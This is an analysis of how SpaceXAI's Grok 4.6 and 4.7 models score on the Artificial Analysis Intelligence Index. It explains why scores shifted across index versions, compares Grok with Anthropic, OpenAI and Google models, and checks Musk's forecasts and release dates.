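| AA-Omniscience, avoiding false answers | 5% | 60.3% | 3.0 |
| HLE-Diamond, expert exam questions | 10% | 21.5% | 2.2 |
| **Total** | 100% | | **about 31** |

Artificial Analysis converts AA-Briefcase Elo ratings to percentages by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so Grok 4.6's rating of 1,538 becomes 51.9%.

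Grok 4.7 scores 35 on this version of the index, and the same arithmetic roughly shows where it improved. If its results in Artificial Analysis' coding tests carry over, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench each add about 1.5 points. Its launch rating on AA-Briefcase adds 0.9, and the lower hallucination rate that Cross reported adds about 0.5. These four changes total 4.4 points, the whole gain.

That estimate is approximate, partly because the coding results come from Grok Build, while the index uses a different harness. But it suggests almost no improvement in science, exam questions and factual recall. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.7 for coding and office work, and those are the areas where it seems to have improved.

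The larger base model seems to have added surprisingly little knowledge. Grok 4.6 recalled 46% of the facts on AA-Omniscience, and Cross reported 47% for Grok 4.7. When SpaceXAI tripled the model's size for Grok 4.5, recall rose from 35% to 52% on an earlier version of the test.

### How 61 became 31

Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August and scores 31 now, although the model is the same. Artificial Analysis changed the tests several times in between, and each change moved the scale:

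| Version of the index | In use | Grok scores |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | April | Grok 4.3: 53 |
| 4.1 | From 16 June | Grok 4.3: 38; Grok 4.5: 54 |
| 4.1.1 | From 6 August | Grok 4.5: 56; Grok 4.6: 61 |
| 4.3 | September | Grok 4.6: 44; Grok 4.7: 46 (both as reported) |
| 5.0.1 | Now | Grok 4.6: 31; Grok 4.7: 35 |

SpaceXAI improved Grok by more than the one-point difference between Grok 4.3's score of 53 in April and Grok 4.5's score of 54 in July. A new version of the index in June had lowered Grok 4.3's score by 15 points, to 38. Artificial Analysis (2026) described that version as a shift toward agent tasks, which were evidently a weakness of Grok 4.3.

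The August patch was much smaller. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade some of the answers and said most scores moved by less than a point.

In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0 and swapped a banking test for AutomationBench-AA. Version 5 brought further replacements. Grok 4.6's results on the old and new tests, as listed by Artificial Analysis, explain most of its fall:

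| Older test | Grok 4.6 | Newer test | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 17.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 44.1% | HLE-Diamond | 21.5% |
| 𝜏³-Banking | 43.3% | AutomationBench-AA | 67.0% |
| CritPt | 19.7% | CritPt v2, hard problems | 40.0% |

Two of the replacements raised its scores, but its Terminal-Bench score fell by much more than either of those rose. Version 5 also dropped a document-reading test on which Grok 4.6 scored 81% and added the science tasks on which it scores 3%.

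Artificial Analysis had good reason to do this, because a test can no longer show which model is best once several score almost 90% on it. But as with its coding index, only scores from the same version are comparable.

### The gap at each release

These are the gaps between Grok and the highest-scoring model at five points in the summer:

| Date | Version | Grok | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
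| 8 July, release of Grok 4.5 | 4.1 | 54 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 6 |
| Early August, Grok 4.5 | 4.1.1 | 56 | Claude Opus 5, 63 | 7 |
| 12 August, release of Grok 4.6 | 4.1.1 | 61 | Claude Opus 5, 63 | 2 |
| September, Grok 4.6 | 4.3 | 44 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | 9 |
| 21 September, release of Grok 4.7 | 4.3 | 46 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | 7 |

The two Grok scores on version 4.3 are less certain than the rest. When Artificial Analysis announced that version, it listed every model down to GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 47. Grok 4.6 was not on the list, which is consistent with a score of 44 but doesn't confirm it.

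On the index, SpaceXAI nearly caught up in August and then lost almost all of that ground within five weeks, mostly because the tests changed. Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by two points on version 4.1.1 and by seven on version 4.3, though neither model had changed. The new tests therefore account for five of the seven points by which the gap grew. The other two points come from Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which both score two points higher than Opus 5.

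It is fairer to compare both releases on version 4.3. Grok 4.6 would have been seven points behind Opus 5, the best model on sale in August. Grok 4.7 was still seven points behind the leaders in September, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, because SpaceXAI's score and the top score had both risen by two points.

By this measure, SpaceXAI kept pace between August and September but didn't catch up. It was also further behind in August than it looked, because its near-tie with Opus 5 depended partly on tests that had become too easy to separate the two models.

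A two-point gain is also close to the index's margin of error. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its scores a 95% confidence interval of ±1 point. If the errors in two scores are independent, the interval for their difference is about ±1.4 points (√2). Rounding adds more doubt, because scores of 44 and 46 could be 44.4 and 45.6, which are only 1.2 points apart. The four-point gain on the current version is stronger evidence that Grok 4.7 is the better model.

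The gap can also be measured by how long SpaceXAI takes to match its rivals' scores. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol within two days of Grok 4.5, and Grok 4.6 matched Sol's score about five weeks later. On version 4.3 of the index, however, Grok 4.6 is three points behind Sol. Grok 4.7, released about ten weeks after Sol, comes within a point of it. Claude Fable 5, which had led the index since 9 June, scores 50 on version 4.3, so Grok 4.7 was still behind a model more than three months old.

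### Second, third, fourth and sixteenth

On 12 August, Grok 4.6 tied with Sol for third place among models, behind Opus 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic made both of the leading models, so SpaceXAI was joint second among companies.

Ranks can also fall quickly. Grok 4.5 was fourth among models and third among companies when it came out. By 17 July, it had dropped to seventh among models and fourth among companies, with its score unchanged at 54, because GPT-5.6 Sol, the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3 had entered the ranking above it (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026).

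Here are several ways to rank Grok 4.7:

| Place | Who or what is being counted | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| First | Models | Artificial Analysis' legal test, 10 October |
| Third | Companies | Agentic coding, according to Musk |
| Fourth | Companies | Intelligence Index 4.3 at launch |
| Seventh | Models | Intelligence Index 4.3 at launch |
| Sixteenth or lower | Models | AA-Briefcase, early December |

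The fourth and seventh places assume that Grok 4.7's reported score of 46 is correct. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each had a higher-scoring model. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48, but it rarely comes up in discussions of whether SpaceXAI has caught "the leaders".

All five places can be correct at once. Decrypt's launch-day phrase "still in second place" is harder to defend, because Grok 4.7 entered the September index seventh among models and fourth among companies, the same places Grok 4.5 held on 17 July.

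A model can rank even lower on leaderboards that list each effort setting separately. GPT-6 Astra has five settings, so it can take up to five places.

### What Musk predicted

Musk's public forecasts for Grok 4.7 became more modest as the release approached. On 13 July, five days after Grok 4.5 came out, he wrote that Grok seemed to be "accelerating the fastest, at least for now", in a post reproduced in Basenor's *Grok's Rise, Explained in 5 Points*. A month later he predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models" after more training on SpaceX data, according to Axios.

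The Standard reports that Cognition, the maker of the FrontierCode test, wrote that Grok 4.6 beat Sol but was slightly behind Opus 5 and Fable 5. Musk replied that Grok 4.7 would surpass all existing models, though he added that Anthropic might soon release better ones.

He was right about Anthropic, so it would be unfair to judge the forecast against Fable 5.1. But the "current models" in mid-August were Opus 5, Fable 5 and Sol, and Grok 4.7 scored below all three on version 4.3, though only one point below Sol. The forecast came true on some individual tests. For example, Grok 4.7 beat Sol and the newer Fable 5.1 at electrical engineering in SpaceXAI's own launch table.

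By 14 September, a week before the release, Musk had lowered the target. IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reports that he put Grok 4.7 at roughly the level of "Opus 5.0", not 5.1, and said the company still had to fix its multimodal performance (its handling of images and other material besides text). His estimate was almost exactly right on Cursor's benchmark, where the two models' best scores were 0.3 points apart, but about five points too high on the Intelligence Index.

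In the same exchange, Musk said that Grok 4.8 would be a clear improvement, that Grok 4.9 might reach the class of GPT-6 Astra or Fable, and that Grok 5 might surpass everything. When a user asked how close Grok 4.8 would be to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across the full range of mental work), Musk answered that Grok 5 would be AGI.

So Musk expected to need two more releases to match September's leading models. At one release every 40 days, the second, Grok 4.9, would have arrived around 10 December.

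### The dates that passed

Musk's release dates were good until August and have been poor since:

| When Musk said it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Early July | Grok 4.5 open to the public on 9 July | Released 8 July |
| By 13 August | Grok 4.7 in three to four weeks | Released 12 days after the end of that period |
| 2 September | Grok 4.7 in ten days | Released nine days late |
| 14 September | Grok 4.8 to finish its main training that week | Musk announced the next stage on 10 November |
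| 10 November | Some Grok Bot users to get Grok 4.8 that week | In reported testing by 29 November |
| Mid-November | One or two more weeks of finishing work | Not released by 6 December |

PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) reported the first of these dates on the morning of the model's release.

A delay of nine or twelve days for Grok 4.7 doesn't matter much to customers, and the reason was sensible. The model was giving up too early on hard tasks and, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), wasn't checking its work rigorously. If SpaceXAI had released the model on time, it would have lacked the two improvements the company advertised most.

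The delay to Grok 4.8 is more serious. In mid-September, Musk expected the model to finish its first phase of training within days and go straight into reinforcement learning. He didn't say it had done so until about seven weeks after that deadline.

### Where Grok 4.7 stands now

Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 by 10 October. On 28 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index. By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second, according to Artificial Analysis. A day later, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis found slightly more capable than Carbon and about 17% cheaper per task.

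Grok 4.7's score of 35 on the Artificial Analysis index is now about level with those of much cheaper models. On 9 November, Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Ember 36, the same score as Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 at its highest setting. The one-point difference is within the margin of error. The median score among models in Grok 4.7's price class is 43.

Some of this decline is due to age, since every model falls in the rankings as newer ones appear, and the price class includes models released two months after SpaceXAI's. SpaceXAI still ranks lower than it did with Grok 4.5 nine days after that model's release, or with Grok 4.6 in early September, because its rank depends on replacing its models often and it has had nothing newer to offer.

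### Waiting for Grok 4.8

SpaceXAI had not released Grok 4.8 by 6 December. Schock (2026), in *Grok 4.8*, describes a rumour that it will come out on 9 December, based on a teaser image containing a "9" that a user on X took to be a date. SpaceXAI hasn't confirmed the rumour. On 29 November, Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) said the model was reportedly in beta testing and had no public price, benchmark result or release date.

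Musk says Grok 4.8 has 2.5 trillion parameters, 19% more than the 2.1 trillion he gave for Grok 4.7. Changes to the software used to train and run it may matter more. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that the company replaced JAX and SGLang, two widely used software packages, with its own systems written in C and C++. Musk gave the rewrite as one reason for the delay. The company also made extensive changes to its fine-tuning data.

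Musk has been unusually restrained about the model's quality. On 10 November he said that its test scores were rising during reinforcement learning, but that it didn't impress him in its current state. Schock reports that when asked how it compared with Claude Opus 5.5, Musk replied "Not as good" and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. He expects Grok 5 to beat Opus 5.5.

These remarks are more believable than his boasts because he has no obvious reason to talk down his own product. If he is right, Grok 4.8 will be behind a model that Anthropic was already selling in early October. But Musk was describing an unfinished version of Grok 4.8, which may have improved since then.

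### How to read the monthly pace

The best evidence that SpaceXAI was catching up comes from before Grok 4.7. On the versions of the index in use from June to August, the company's top score rose from 38 to 61 in about 15 weeks. A change of scale can't explain this large gain, because the June and August versions were nearly the same.

But other companies made similar gains at the same time. In early June, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above 50 on the index. By mid-July six companies did, including Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out eight days after Grok 4.5 and scored three points higher. SpaceXAI's rise is therefore weak evidence that it can improve its models faster than its rivals can.

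The number of releases is weak evidence too. Suppose one company improves its model by three points every 40 days and another by six points every 80 days. After 80 days they have made the same progress. The first company's customers benefit from getting half of the improvement sooner, but the company isn't catching up with the second.

Catching up depends on progress per month, and OpenAI improved faster than SpaceXAI over the summer. OpenAI's best score on version 4.3 rose from 47 with GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 53 with GPT-6 Astra in September, a gain of six points in roughly two months. SpaceXAI gained two points in 40 days. It would have needed about four to match OpenAI's pace, although the two-point shortfall is close to the margin of error.

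The gap may also be wider than it appears from released models. Axios noted in August that the leading companies had stronger models waiting, including some they considered too sensitive to release. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told Axios he "wouldn't say" SpaceX and Meta had "caught up to OpenAI or Anthropic." He said this the week Grok 4.6 was released, when SpaceXAI looked closer to the leaders than it has since.

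The quick releases have now stopped. By 6 December, customers had waited 76 days for Grok 4.8, a day longer than the whole period from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.7. The software rewrite could still prove worthwhile if it lets SpaceXAI train later models faster, and the time between Grok 4.8 and Grok 4.9 will be the first test of that. Meanwhile, the median score for Grok's price class has risen. Grok 4.8 would have to score eight points more than Grok 4.7 just to reach it, which is twice the improvement that Grok 4.7 made over Grok 4.6.
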